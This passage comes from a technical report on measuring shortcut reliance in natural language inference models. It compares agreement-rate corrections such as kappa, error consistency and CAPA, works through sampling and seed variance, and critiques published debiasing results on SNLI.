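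A more accurate sub-model makes the rate more sensitive to ordinary changes in main-model accuracy. Chance agreement changes by a_B − (1 − a_B)/(k − 1) points for each point of main-model accuracy. With three labels, that is 0.25 points for a sub-model that is 50% accurate and about 0.78 points for one that is 85% accurate.

### Kappa, error consistency and CAPA

The usual way to correct an agreement rate is to subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide by the largest excess possible:

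(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The result is 1 when agreement is complete and 0 when observed agreement equals expected agreement. Three common measures have this form but define observed and expected agreement differently.

Cohen's kappa on labels uses A as the observed agreement. Its expected agreement depends on how often each model predicts each label, regardless of which answers are correct, so kappa corrects for models that favor the same label but barely corrects for accuracy. If the main model predicts each of three labels a third of the time, the expected agreement is 33.3%. A perfect model on balanced data then gets a kappa of (0.70 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.55. All of this seemingly substantial agreement with a biased model comes from both models being right.

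Error consistency takes accuracy into account. Its observed agreement is the fraction of examples that both models get right or both get wrong, and its expected agreement is a_M a_B + (1 − a_M)(1 − a_B). For a perfect main model, both equal a_B, so error consistency is zero. However, it counts two different wrong labels as agreement.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to fix this. It also uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top labels. Goel and colleagues point out that two models with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 for opposite answers count as disagreeing even though they are nearly identical. If pᵢ(y) and bᵢ(y) are the probabilities that the main model and the sub-model give label y on example i, then

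observed = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_y pᵢ(y) bᵢ(y)

expected = p̄ b̄ + (1 − p̄)(1 − b̄) / (k − 1)

where p̄ and b̄ are the average probabilities that the two models give the correct label. The observed part is the agreement one would get by drawing each model's answer at random from its probabilities.

If the evaluator replaces each model's probabilities with 1 for its top label and 0 for the rest, the observed agreement becomes A and the expected agreement becomes C. This version directly corrects a bias agreement rate, and with two labels it is identical to error consistency. The value computed from probabilities can change even when debiasing alters only the main model's confidence, so an evaluator who reports that value should state that it uses probabilities.

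The table compares the measures for a 70% accurate sub-model and several possible main models. It assumes three balanced labels, main models that predict each label equally often, and the top-label version of CAPA.

| Main model | A | Kappa on labels | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 70.0% | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Random guesser | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% accurate, independent errors | 64.5% | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
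| 90% accurate, every error repeats the sub-model's wrong label | 80.0% | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 90% accurate, every error is on a bias-conflicting example but with the other wrong label | 70.0% | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 90% accurate, every error is on a bias-aligned example | 60.0% | 0.40 | −0.18 | −0.13 |

Only CAPA clearly separates the model that repeats the sub-model's mistakes from the one that gives different wrong answers on the same examples. The second model has the same agreement rate and label kappa as a perfect model. But the perfect model and the random guesser both score zero on error consistency and CAPA, so either measure has to be read together with accuracy.

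Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare language models, and their results suggest that it measures a real similarity between them. When 9 language models judged free-text answers from 39 others, they gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for the accuracy of the judged models. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, beyond what their accuracies would predict. When a strong model was trained on a weaker model's labels, it gained more if the two made different mistakes. None of these experiments involved a deliberately biased model, so they don't show how well CAPA measures reliance on a shortcut.

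These measures still depend on accuracy, even after correcting for it. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) stress in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that error consistency can't be high when two classifiers have very different accuracies. Against a 70% accurate sub-model, the highest possible value is 0.22 for a main model at 95% accuracy, 0.41 at 90% and 0.74 at 80%. The main model reaches these values when all its errors are on examples that the sub-model also gets wrong. So if debiasing lowers accuracy, error consistency can rise even if the share of errors on bias-conflicting examples stays the same. CAPA has a similar ceiling, which rises from 0.44 to 0.76 as accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

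Klein and colleagues also interpret error consistency using a simple model, in which one classifier copies whether the other is right or wrong on some share of the examples and otherwise behaves independently. When the two classifiers are equally accurate, error consistency equals the share copied. This also holds when their accuracies differ, provided the copied classifier is right on exactly half of the examples, so Klein and colleagues recommend choosing test conditions that put its accuracy at 50%.

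An evaluator can follow this advice by sampling equal numbers of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples. Error consistency then equals the main model's accuracy on the bias-aligned examples minus its accuracy on the bias-conflicting ones. For the NLI system that scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part, that would be 0.21. The two accuracies contain the same information, and most readers will find them easier to interpret.

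### Why independence is a doubtful baseline

All of these corrections for accuracy compare the models with a pair whose errors are independent. A positive value shows only that the errors are related, and a shared shortcut is one of several possible reasons. *Accuracy Measures for the Comparison of Classifiers* (2012) questions chance corrections more generally, because lucky guesses depend on the algorithm behind each classifier. A proper correction would need a separate model of chance for each classifier, which may be impossible to build.

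Shared difficulty is the most obvious alternative explanation. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), which compares 45 vision models with human observers, shows that error consistency is a rescaled covariance between one observer's correctness and the other's. It is therefore positive whenever both tend to fail on the same items, whatever the reason. For instance, a long or badly written hypothesis may confuse both a hypothesis-only model and a careful full-input model.

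Suppose half of the test examples are easier for both models. The main model scores 98% on the easier half and 82% on the harder half, and the sub-model scores 85% and 55%, so their overall accuracies are still 90% and 70%. If their errors are independent within each half, the models agree on 66.3% of the examples, 1.8 percentage points more than the formula for C predicts. Neither model has influenced the other, and the extra agreement comes only from the difference in difficulty, yet CAPA is 0.05 and error consistency is 0.07.

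Wrong labels in the test set have a larger effect. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and the main model always gives the true answer, so it scores 95%. The sub-model gives the true answer on 70% of the examples, so the two models agree on 70%. But the sub-model is marked wrong on most of the mislabeled examples, and its measured accuracy, a_B, is only 67.25%. The formula predicts 64.7% agreement, and CAPA comes out at 0.15. The agreement rate is also above a_B, which proves that the models share answers that are marked wrong, but here those answers are correct and the labels are wrong.

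These numbers are invented, but real models clearly violate independence. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the development examples. Independent models with the same accuracies, about 84%, would agree on only 72%.

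All 100 runs got the same 526 of the 9,815 examples wrong, and McCoy and colleagues found several likely reasons. In one example, the premise states that 58% of a company's hospital beds are empty. The hypothesis repeats the figure and adds "said the report". The official label is entailment, although the premise never mentions a report, so the label is arguably wrong. Other examples require counting or knowledge of the world. In some, the premise and hypothesis share many words but the label is not entailment, which suggests that the runs also share the word overlap shortcut. A measure of shared errors counts all of these cases together.

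Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of language models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure, 87%, on legal questions and attributes many of the shared mistakes to attractive wrong options.

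These results contradict the assumption that models spread their wrong answers evenly. Goel and colleagues adopted it because multiple-choice options have no fixed meaning across questions, so a model's overall rate of choosing "option B" isn't informative. NLI labels do have a fixed meaning, so an evaluator can do better by measuring how often each model gives each wrong label. Suppose both models, when wrong, choose one wrong label 80% of the time and the other 20%. Their wrong answers would then match by chance in 68% of cases instead of 50%. This raises chance agreement in the running example only from 64.5% to 65.0%, because independent models would both be wrong on just 3% of the examples. The assumption that the models err independently of each other matters more.

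In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated the chance baseline from data instead of assuming that wrong answers are spread evenly. For each pair among 38 language models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question match. A question with one very tempting wrong answer therefore gets a higher baseline. On average, pairs still shared more errors than this baseline predicted, so tempting answers did not fully explain the shared errors.

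This approach can fail to detect a shortcut that the other models also use. Those models tend to choose the same wrong answers, which raises the baseline to include the effect the evaluator wants to measure. A main model that relied on the shortcut as much as the others would look unbiased.

A better baseline would be a reference model with the same architecture and accuracy as the main model, trained on data where the shortcut doesn't predict the label. Its agreement with the sub-model would include the effects of accuracy, shared difficulty and wrong test labels, but not reliance on the shortcut. For example, if the main model agrees with the sub-model on 72% of the examples and the reference model agrees with the sub-model on 67%, the shortcut probably accounts for about five points, not the 7.5 that the formula for C would suggest.

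Such a reference model is easy to build for a planted cue, because the researcher can train another copy of the model on data where the cue is random. It is much harder to build for natural shortcuts, because training data without the shortcut may not exist, and a model trained without it will usually score lower on an ordinary test set, where the shortcut still helps. Matching the accuracies may then require more training data or a different stopping point, which can change the model in other ways. Without a reference model, an evaluator can still report CAPA, but should describe a positive value as shared errors, not shared bias.

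It is unclear how far these concerns apply to a biased sub-model, because the evidence above comes from models that received the whole input. A hypothesis-only model fails on many examples because it lacks the premise, and those examples may not be difficult for a full-input model. Goel and colleagues also found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty may matter less than the calculation above suggests.

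### Sampling error and differences between training runs

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would give a somewhat different rate. The standard error of an agreement rate on N examples is

√(A(1 − A) / N)

For a rate of 64.5% on 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.48 points, and the 95% interval extends about 0.9 points to either side. On 1,000 examples, such as a small hard set, the interval extends about three points to either side.

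Error consistency is noisier. Klein and colleagues simulated classifiers with a true error consistency of 0.5 and found that the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 examples. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, it should be about 0.04 with 10,000. The intervals are wider when accuracy is close to 100%, because there are few errors to compare. Small samples also make the estimates too low on average, because in some of them one model makes no errors and the value is zero. Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 examples and aiming for an accuracy around 75%, and no higher than 90%, a limit BERT already reaches on SNLI.

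They also added intervals to a published ranking of 52 image models by their error consistency with humans, and every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbors. The data still supported the broader finding that humans resemble each other more than the models resemble humans.

To judge a debiasing result, the evaluator needs the uncertainty of the difference between two rates. Both rates come from the same examples and the same sub-model, so most of the sampling error cancels out. Only examples on which agreement changed affect the difference. If agreement ended on b examples and began on c others, the rate fell by (b − c)/N, and the standard error of the fall is

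√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

Suppose debiasing ended agreement on 540 of 10,000 examples and created it on 460. The agreement rate then falls by 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.32, which puts the fall about 2.5 standard errors from zero. An evaluator who treated the two rates as if they came from separate test sets would calculate a standard error of 0.68 and wrongly conclude that the fall could easily be due to chance. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses the same two counts.

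For error consistency and CAPA, a paired bootstrap is simpler than a formula. The evaluator draws 10,000 examples from the test set with replacement, recomputes the measure for the main model before and after debiasing on that draw, and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The evaluator should also recompute the accuracies and the expected agreement on each draw, since these are estimates too. Athreya and Malladi note that the paired bootstrap gives a tighter comparison than checking whether two separate intervals overlap.

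None of these methods accounts for differences between training runs, because they vary the test examples while keeping the two trained models fixed. If the evaluator trained the main model once before debiasing and once after, part of the difference in results could come from the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights and the order of the data.

The 100 runs by McCoy and colleagues show how large this part can be. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on HANS examples where the hypothesis swaps the subject and object of the premise, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that relies on word overlap gets these examples wrong, so the runs relied on this shortcut to very different degrees without any debiasing.

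Across all HANS examples of this general type, in which the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise and the answer is not entailment, the standard deviation between runs was 12 points. If runs vary as much after debiasing as before, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 17 points, so a single pair of runs could easily show a large improvement by luck. Averaging five runs before debiasing and five after would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 7.6 points.

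Agreement rates on the ordinary test set probably vary less. On average, two of these runs gave different labels to 6.9% of the MultiNLI examples. Agreement with a fixed sub-model can change only on examples where the main model's label changes, so the rates for two typical runs can differ by at most about seven points. The difference will usually be much smaller, because some label changes create agreement and others remove it. McCoy and colleagues didn't compute agreement with a biased sub-model, so the actual spread is unknown, and an evaluator has to measure it for the models in question.

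*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which examines cognitive biases in large language models, notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because of their cost, and uses three. Three runs are much better than one, but they give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the one calculated from them.

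Suppose an evaluator trains five models before debiasing and five after, and the average agreement rate falls by two points. If the rates within each group have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the fall is 0.63 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points. A paired test on one model from each group might have given a standard error of about 0.3 points, making the size of the fall look more certain than it is.

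Even this captures only variation from the seeds that the evaluator changed. McCoy and colleagues started every run from the same pretrained BERT and suspected that repeating the pretraining would produce more variation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) supports this suspicion. Its seven pretraining seeds, each combined with fourteen fine-tuning seeds, produced models that generalized very differently. The pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance, and 73.6% in a replication with 43 pretraining seeds. Comparing agreement before and after debiasing is still fair when every run starts from the same pretrained model. But the size of the drop in agreement may be specific to that model, and running more fine-tuning seeds can't show whether it is.

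## Finding which predictions caused the drop

Even a fall in agreement far larger than sampling error may not show whether the main model improved. To find out, the evaluator has to look at which predictions changed. This requires both models' predictions and the correct labels, but no new data.

### Three ways for agreement to fall

Let E be the main model's accuracy on the bias-aligned examples, H its accuracy on the bias-conflicting examples and s its matching-error share. The bias-aligned examples make up a share a_B of the test set, because a_B is the sub-model's accuracy. On these examples the two models agree whenever the main model is right. On the bias-conflicting examples they agree only when the main model repeats the sub-model's mistake. So

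A = a_B E + (1 − a_B)(1 − H) s

If the evaluator keeps the same sub-model and test set, a_B can't change, so A can fall only if H rises, E falls, or s falls.

Debiasing is meant to raise H. When H rises, the main model gets more examples right where the shortcut points to the wrong label. If E falls, the main model has lost correct answers on examples where the shortcut would have helped. If s falls, more of its mistakes on the bias-conflicting examples differ from the sub-model's, but they are still mistakes. In a task with two labels, s cannot fall, because two models that are both wrong must give the same label. With three labels, errors unrelated to the sub-model's would match them about half the time.

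Suppose a test set has 1,000 examples and the sub-model labels 700 of them correctly. The table shows a baseline and three debiased models, each of which differs from the baseline in one respect.

| Main model | Right on 700 bias-aligned | Right on 300 bias-conflicting | Errors that match the sub-model's | Agreement rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 665 | 240 | 48 of 60 | 71.3% | 90.5% |
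| Higher H | 665 | 270 | 24 of 30 | 68.9% | 93.5% |
| Lower E | 641 | 240 | 48 of 60 | 68.9% | 88.1% |
| Lower s | 665 | 240 | 24 of 60 | 68.9% | 90.5% |

All three debiased models agree with the sub-model on 68.9% of the examples, but only the one with the higher H has improved. The model with the lower E has lost 24 correct answers. The model with the lower s gets as many examples right as before, but 24 of its wrong answers have changed to a different wrong label.

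Accuracy distinguishes these models only because each of them changed in a single respect. A fourth model could be right on 652 bias-aligned and 253 bias-conflicting examples, with 37 of its 47 bias-conflicting errors matching the sub-model's. Its agreement rate would be 68.9% and its accuracy 90.5%, the same as for the model with the lower s. An evaluator with only those two figures couldn't tell the two models apart, even though the fourth has traded accuracy on the bias-aligned examples for real progress on the bias-conflicting ones.

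The rate is also more sensitive to changes in E than to changes in H or s. Starting from the baseline in the table, a one-point fall in E lowers A by 0.70 points, a one-point rise in H lowers it by 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 points, and a one-point fall in s lowers it by 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 points. A point of accuracy lost on the bias-aligned examples therefore lowers agreement about three times as much as a point gained on the bias-conflicting ones. A ten-point rise in H produces the 2.4-point fall in the table, and so does a fall of only 3.4 points in E.

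For the same reason, agreement can stay flat when a model improves. If debiasing raised the number of correct answers to 689 on the bias-aligned examples and 270 on the bias-conflicting ones, and 24 of the 30 remaining bias-conflicting errors matched the bias, accuracy would rise to 95.9% but agreement would still be 71.3%.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, combine E and H in a single number, their harmonic mean:

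AC = 2EH / (E + H)

They proposed it for choosing settings and checkpoints on a validation set that consists mostly of bias-aligned images, where ordinary accuracy would mainly reflect E. In the example above, the measure rises from 86.9% to 92.4% for the model with the higher H and falls to 85.4% for the model with the lower E. It stays at 86.9% for the model with the lower s because it does not depend on which wrong label a model predicted.

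A fall in s from 80% to around 50% may be a partial success, in that the shortcut no longer attracts the model's errors. If s falls below 50%, the main model may have learned to avoid the sub-model's label, which also requires using the shortcut. Clark and colleagues produced this effect in a dataset where one token usually gave away the label and another token showed when the first was unreliable. On test examples marked as unreliable, the first token was random, so a model that ignored it would assign an average probability of 33% to the label that token pointed to. Their main model, trained with product of experts, assigned that label an average of 22.5%.

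Other bias scores have the same weakness. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) studies language models whose answers to multiple-choice questions change when the options are reordered. A common score measures how unevenly a model's answers are spread across the letters A, B, C and so on. The paper shows that, if every option appears equally often at every position, this score is the product of two quantities: the share of questions whose answer changes with the order, and how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters. Correcting for a model's favorite letters mainly reduced the unevenness. Combining the answers from one order and its reverse mainly reduced the share of questions whose answer changed, but partly by making the model choose the same wrong option in every order. The paper recommends reporting both quantities together with accuracy.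 Reporting E, H and s would serve the same purpose for an agreement rate.

### Dividing the fall and counting the changes

When E, H and s all change at once, an evaluator can still work out how much each contributed. Write 0 for the values before debiasing and 1 for those after, and let H̄ and s̄ be the averages of the two. Then

change through E = a_B (E₁ − E₀)

change through H = −(1 − a_B) s̄ (H₁ − H₀)

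change through s = (1 − a_B)(1 − H̄)(s₁ − s₀)

The three parts add up exactly to A₁ − A₀. For the model with 652 and 253 correct answers, the parts are −1.3, −1.0 and −0.1 points. More than half of the fall in agreement comes from lost correct answers, even though accuracy is unchanged.

These parts are still net figures. If H rises from 240 to 270 correct answers, the main model may have corrected 30 mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 50 and made 20 new ones. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026), which compares a model's predictions on original and transformed inputs, separates three kinds of changed answer: from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong answer to another. The difference between the first two rates is the change in accuracy, and the sum of all three is the share of predictions that changed, so accuracy can stay almost the same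 even when many predictions change.

To apply this to an agreement rate, the evaluator sorts the changed predictions by whether the example is bias-aligned. Only the following changes remove an agreement:

- a right answer on a bias-aligned example becomes wrong;
- a mistake shared with the sub-model becomes a right answer;
- a mistake shared with the sub-model becomes a different mistake.

The reverse changes create an agreement. Other changes, such as correcting a mistake that the sub-model did not share, affect accuracy but not agreement.

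Sorting the predictions also produces lists of examples to read. If most of the newly correct examples have hypotheses containing "nobody" or "not", and the model previously answered contradiction, the improvement plausibly involves the negation shortcut. If they have nothing obvious in common, the main model may have become better at the task, or the changes may be the usual differences between two training runs. Comparing two runs trained in the same way shows how many answers change in each direction without any debiasing.

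### How much E contributes in published results

Few papers report s, but many report accuracy on both the full test set and the hard set, which is enough to estimate E. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did so for two main models on SNLI, BERT and the older recurrent network InferSent. They debiased each with product of experts and with a form of reweighting. The hard set holds the roughly 33% of test examples that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so

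E ≈ (accuracy − 0.33 H) / 0.67

The values of E and the last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracies. The last column assumes that s stayed the same and that every error on the hard set matched the classifier's, which makes the contribution of H as large as possible for a constant s.

| Main model and method | E before and after | H before and after | Change in A through E | Largest change in A through H |
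|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, product of experts | 95.5% → 94.0% | 80.5% → 82.2% | −1.0 points | −0.5 points |
| BERT, reweighting | 95.5% → 92.8% | 80.5% → 83.0% | −1.8 points | −0.8 points |
| InferSent, product of experts | 91.8% → 83.6% | 68.9% → 73.7% | −5.5 points | −1.6 points |
| InferSent, reweighting | 91.8% → 73.8% | 68.9% → 73.1% | −12.1 points | −1.4 points |

In every row, the fall in E lowers agreement more than the rise in H does. This doesn't make all four results bad, because a biased model gets some of the bias-aligned examples right by using the shortcut, and it should lose a few of those correct answers when it stops. BERT with product of experts lost about 1.4 points on the bias-aligned examples and gained 1.6 on the others, which fits a modest reduction in reliance on the shortcut.

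InferSent with reweighting gained four points on the bias-conflicting examples but lost about 18 on the bias-aligned ones, and its overall accuracy dropped from 84.2% to 73.5%. Its agreement with the classifier would probably have fallen by 12 or 13 points, far more than BERT's, so ranking these methods by how much they reduced agreement would put it first.

### A fall from 49.85% to 45.00% on SNLI

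Mathew's claim of reduced bias rests largely on an agreement rate, and it is an example of how little can be concluded from that rate and accuracy together. The main model was ELECTRA-small, trained on all of SNLI with and without debiasing. With debiasing, its agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%, while its accuracy on the 9,824 test examples fell from 89.30% to 89.10%. The counts and ranges in the rest of this analysis are calculated from these published figures, and Mathew does not report them.

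The calculation requires the accuracy of the hypothesis-only model, and the paper gives two values for it. The abstract and most of the text give 57.7%, while the results table lists 45.80% next to the agreement rates. Mathew also cites Poliak and colleagues for 57.7%, but their hypothesis-only model scored 69.0% on SNLI.

If the right value is 57.7%, the reported agreement rate of 45.00% is impossible, because two models with accuracies of 89.10% and 57.7% must agree on at least 46.8% of the examples. Either 57.7% belongs to another model or test set, or one of the other figures is wrong.

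With an accuracy of 45.80%, the figures are at least consistent with each other. But the sub-model is weak, since hypothesis-only models usually score more than 20 points higher on SNLI. The results table lists its training time as 0.2 hours, compared with 3.2 hours for the standard model of the same architecture. Shorter inputs explain some of that difference, but the sub-model may also have been undertrained. If so, it would have missed much of the hypothesis shortcut, and agreement with it wouldn't show whether the main model still used the part it missed.

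A perfect model would agree with this sub-model on 45.80% of the examples, slightly more than the debiased model does, so the debiased model must be wrong on at least 78 bias-aligned examples. Those errors alone are no cause for concern, because an equally accurate model whose errors were unrelated to the sub-model's would agree with it on about 43.8%. The comparison with chance favors Mathew's interpretation. Agreement was about six points above chance before debiasing and about one point above it afterwards, so the small loss of accuracy cannot explain the drop in agreement.

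The debiased model has only 20 fewer correct answers than the standard one, but 476 fewer agreements. These totals don't show how the errors are split between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples. But if the debiased model gained correct answers on the bias-conflicting examples, it must have lost even more on the bias-aligned ones. This rules out an increase in H with no loss elsewhere, the best outcome in the 1,000-example comparison.

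Based on the published figures, H was between 80.3% and 86.4% before debiasing and between 81.4% and 90.7% after. These ranges overlap, so H may have risen by as much as ten points, stayed the same or fallen by as much as five. The table shows two possible results of debiasing that start from the same invented baseline and fit all the published percentages.

| | Before debiasing | After, with s still at 80% | After, with E unchanged |
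|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 4,499 bias-aligned | 4,253 | 3,980 | 4,253 |
| Right on 5,325 bias-conflicting | 4,520 | 4,773 | 4,500 |
| Wrong with the sub-model's label | 644 | 441 | 168 |
| Wrong with the other wrong label | 161 | 111 | 657 |
| E | 94.5% | 88.5% | 94.5% |
| H | 84.9% | 89.6% | 84.5% |
| Agreement rate | 49.85% | 45.00% | 45.00% |
| Accuracy | 89.30% | 89.10% | 89.10% |

If s stayed at 80%, the main model became almost equally accurate on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples, which is the goal of debiasing. If E stayed the same, H fell slightly and the main model only replaced hundreds of wrong labels with other wrong labels. This second case seems less likely, because s would have to drop to 20%, well below the 50% expected from unrelated errors. But debiasing can push a model in that direction, as Clark and colleagues found with a model that worked against its sub-model.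 Many mixtures of the two cases are also possible.

Mathew also attributes 38.6% of the standard model's errors to dataset artifacts, which could help identify the predictions that caused the drop, but doesn't explain how to recognize such errors. If they are the errors that match the sub-model's, the standard model would share 406 of its 1,051 errors with the sub-model, and H would have been 80.4% before debiasing. Since H was at least 81.4% afterward, it would have risen by at least one point, while E would have fallen by at least 1.5 points.

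That would be evidence of some real improvement, but it would also mean that the standard model made only eight errors on the 4,499 bias-aligned examples, an accuracy of 99.8%. This is implausible because BERT, a more accurate model overall, scored about 95.5% on the SNLI examples that a much better hypothesis-only classifier got right. The 38.6% probably measures something else, such as errors on hypotheses with suspicious words.

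### The method and the other tests

The way Mathew computed the weights gives another reason to want the separate accuracies. The method is a form of reweighting, and each example's weight, before rescaling, is

weight = 1 / (c^λ + ε)

where c is the highest probability the hypothesis-only model gives to any label, λ sets the strength of the debiasing and ε is a small constant that the formula adds to the denominator. Unlike in Clark and colleagues' reweighting, the correct label does not enter the weight.

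The hypothesis-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 on both the chess pair and the bench pair from the start of the report. Clark and colleagues' method gives the chess pair a weight of 0.10 and the bench pair, where the shortcut fails, a weight of 0.95. With λ = 1.5, Mathew's formula gives both pairs a weight of about 1.17, compared with 5.20 for an example on which the hypothesis-only model gives all three labels equal probability. Under this formula, the main model therefore learns less from examples on which the hypothesis-only model is confident, whether its prediction is right or wrong. This could still reduce reliance on the shortcut, because confident predictions are usually right, but it gives less reason to expect a large rise in H.

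The weights printed in the paper don't follow from this formula either. An example with a confidence of 0.38 has a weight of 2.74, and one with a confidence of 0.91 has a weight of 0.27, a ratio of about ten. With λ = 1.5, the formula gives a ratio of about 3.7, and rescaling all the weights would not change this ratio.

The paper also presents λ = 1.5 as the best setting from a sweep over debiasing strengths. But the caption describes that sweep as simulated and as an illustration of a theoretical effect, so it is not experimental evidence. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues ran a real sweep, training InferSent with several strengths of reweighting. Stronger debiasing lowered accuracy on the full SNLI test set but raised it on the hard set over a wide range of strengths. A similar pattern in ELECTRA-small would have been much more convincing evidence of a rise in H than a single pair of agreement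 rates.

Mathew's other tests provide some direct evidence. One uses 150 SNLI test examples that contain a negation word and whose premise and hypothesis overlap heavily. Only 42 are contradictions and 89 are entailments. A model that predicted contradiction whenever a negation word appeared would score 28%, so the set is a sensible place to look for reliance on that shortcut. The debiased model scored 82.7% and the standard model 78.9%.

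The gap is in the right direction but amounts to about six examples. If, for instance, the debiased model corrected ten of the standard model's mistakes and made four new ones, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. (A score of 78.9% isn't possible on exactly 150 examples, since 118 correct answers make 78.7% and 119 make 79.3%.) The standard model's high score also shows that it was already far from following the negation rule blindly.

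Mathew also tested both models on sets of 200 to 500 constructed examples covering negation, paraphrase, word overlap and numbers. The debiased model did better in every category, by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, with the largest gains on negation and word overlap. Gains in every category are more encouraging than a gain in one, and these tests do not depend on the hypothesis-only model. But the gains amount to between 3 and 17 examples per category, and the paper does not report how much the results vary across training runs. The gains could also come from a general improvement unrelated to the hypothesis shortcut.

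One of the constructed hypotheses, "A person is not sad", shows the kind of change that debiasing should cause. The standard model classified it as a contradiction, and the debiased model correctly classified it as an entailment. But Mathew acknowledges that both models make similar mistakes on examples with many negations and have trouble with numbers. The results are compatible with a small reduction in reliance on the negation shortcut, but they don't establish one or show that the 4.85-point fall in agreement measures its size.

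### The counts that would settle it

Five counts for each main model would have determined E, H and s, and anyone who can compute the agreement rate on labeled data can produce these counts. The table lists the values consistent with the published figures, assuming the hypothesis-only model was 45.80% accurate. Knowing any one value in a column would determine the others, up to rounding. Sorting the examples by their groups before and after debiasing would also have shown how many answers moved in each direction.

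| Test examples | Standard model | Debiased model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-aligned, right | 4,173 to 4,499 | 3,925 to 4,421 |
| Bias-aligned, wrong | 0 to 326 | 78 to 574 |
| Bias-conflicting, right | 4,274 to 4,600 | 4,332 to 4,828 |
| Bias-conflicting, wrong with the sub-model's label | 398 to 724 | 0 to 496 |
| Bias-conflicting, wrong with the other wrong label | 1 to 653 | 1 to 993 |

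## Drops caused by lost accuracy or a reversed bias

Agreement with a biased sub-model can fall without any improvement in reasoning, either because the main model has become worse at the task or because it has learned to avoid the sub-model's answers. A classifier by Asael and colleagues is an example of the first problem. The second is common in visual question answering, where models can score higher on one popular test set by avoiding the answers that a question-only model would give.

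### A classifier that scores the premise

An ordinary NLI classifier receives both sentences and gives each label a probability. Asael and colleagues trained a language model to work the other way round. It receives a label and the hypothesis, then estimates the probability of the premise word by word. To classify a pair, they score the premise three times, once with each label, and use Bayes' rule to turn the scores into label probabilities:

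p(label | premise, hypothesis) ∝ p(premise | label, hypothesis) × p(label | hypothesis)

A hypothesis-only model estimates the last factor, called the prior. Asael and colleagues replace it with a uniform prior of 1/3 for each label, so the predicted label is the one that makes the premise most probable.

For the bench pair from the start of the report, suppose the premise "A park bench stands empty in the snow" is six times as probable given the label entailment as given neutral or contradiction. With a uniform prior, entailment has a probability of 6/8 = 0.75. If the hypothesis-only model's output is used as the prior instead, contradiction starts at 0.90 because of the word "nobody", and the other two labels start at 0.05 each. Contradiction is then the most probable label, at 0.72.

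The uniform prior removes the hypothesis bias in a precise sense. Take one hypothesis and average the model's probability for a label over every possible premise, weighting each premise by how probable the model makes it:

Σ p(label | premise, hypothesis) p(premise | hypothesis) = p(label | hypothesis) Σ p(premise | label, hypothesis) = p(label | hypothesis)

The second sum is 1 because it covers all premises. The average therefore equals the prior, 1/3, so the hypothesis alone does not make any label more likely.

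But this proof holds even if the model is inaccurate. A model that ignored the label when scoring premises would give every label a probability of 1/3 on every example, so it would be unbiased but no better than guessing.

### The gap and the correlation

Asael and colleagues measure bias by the gap Δ, which is accuracy on the standard test set minus accuracy on the hard set. They also measure it by ρ, the correlation between a model's predictions and those of a fully biased model. They don't say which correlation coefficient they use, and it isn't obvious how to correlate labels that have no numerical order.

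Their results suggest that ρ correlates whether the two models are right or wrong on each example, not which labels they predict. They report a ρ of 0.005 on SNLI for a model that always predicts the most common label. Predictions that never vary have no defined correlation with anything, but such a model is right on some examples and wrong on others. For a correlation of this kind,

ρ = Δ √((1 − a_B) / (a_B a_M (1 − a_M)))

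where a_M and a_B are again the accuracies of the main model and the sub-model. In the experiment on word overlap, this formula gives 0.173 for the ordinary classifier and −0.035 for the generative one, while Asael and colleagues report 0.171 and −0.043. For a fine-tuned version of the generative classifier, the formula gives 0.107 and they report 0.106.

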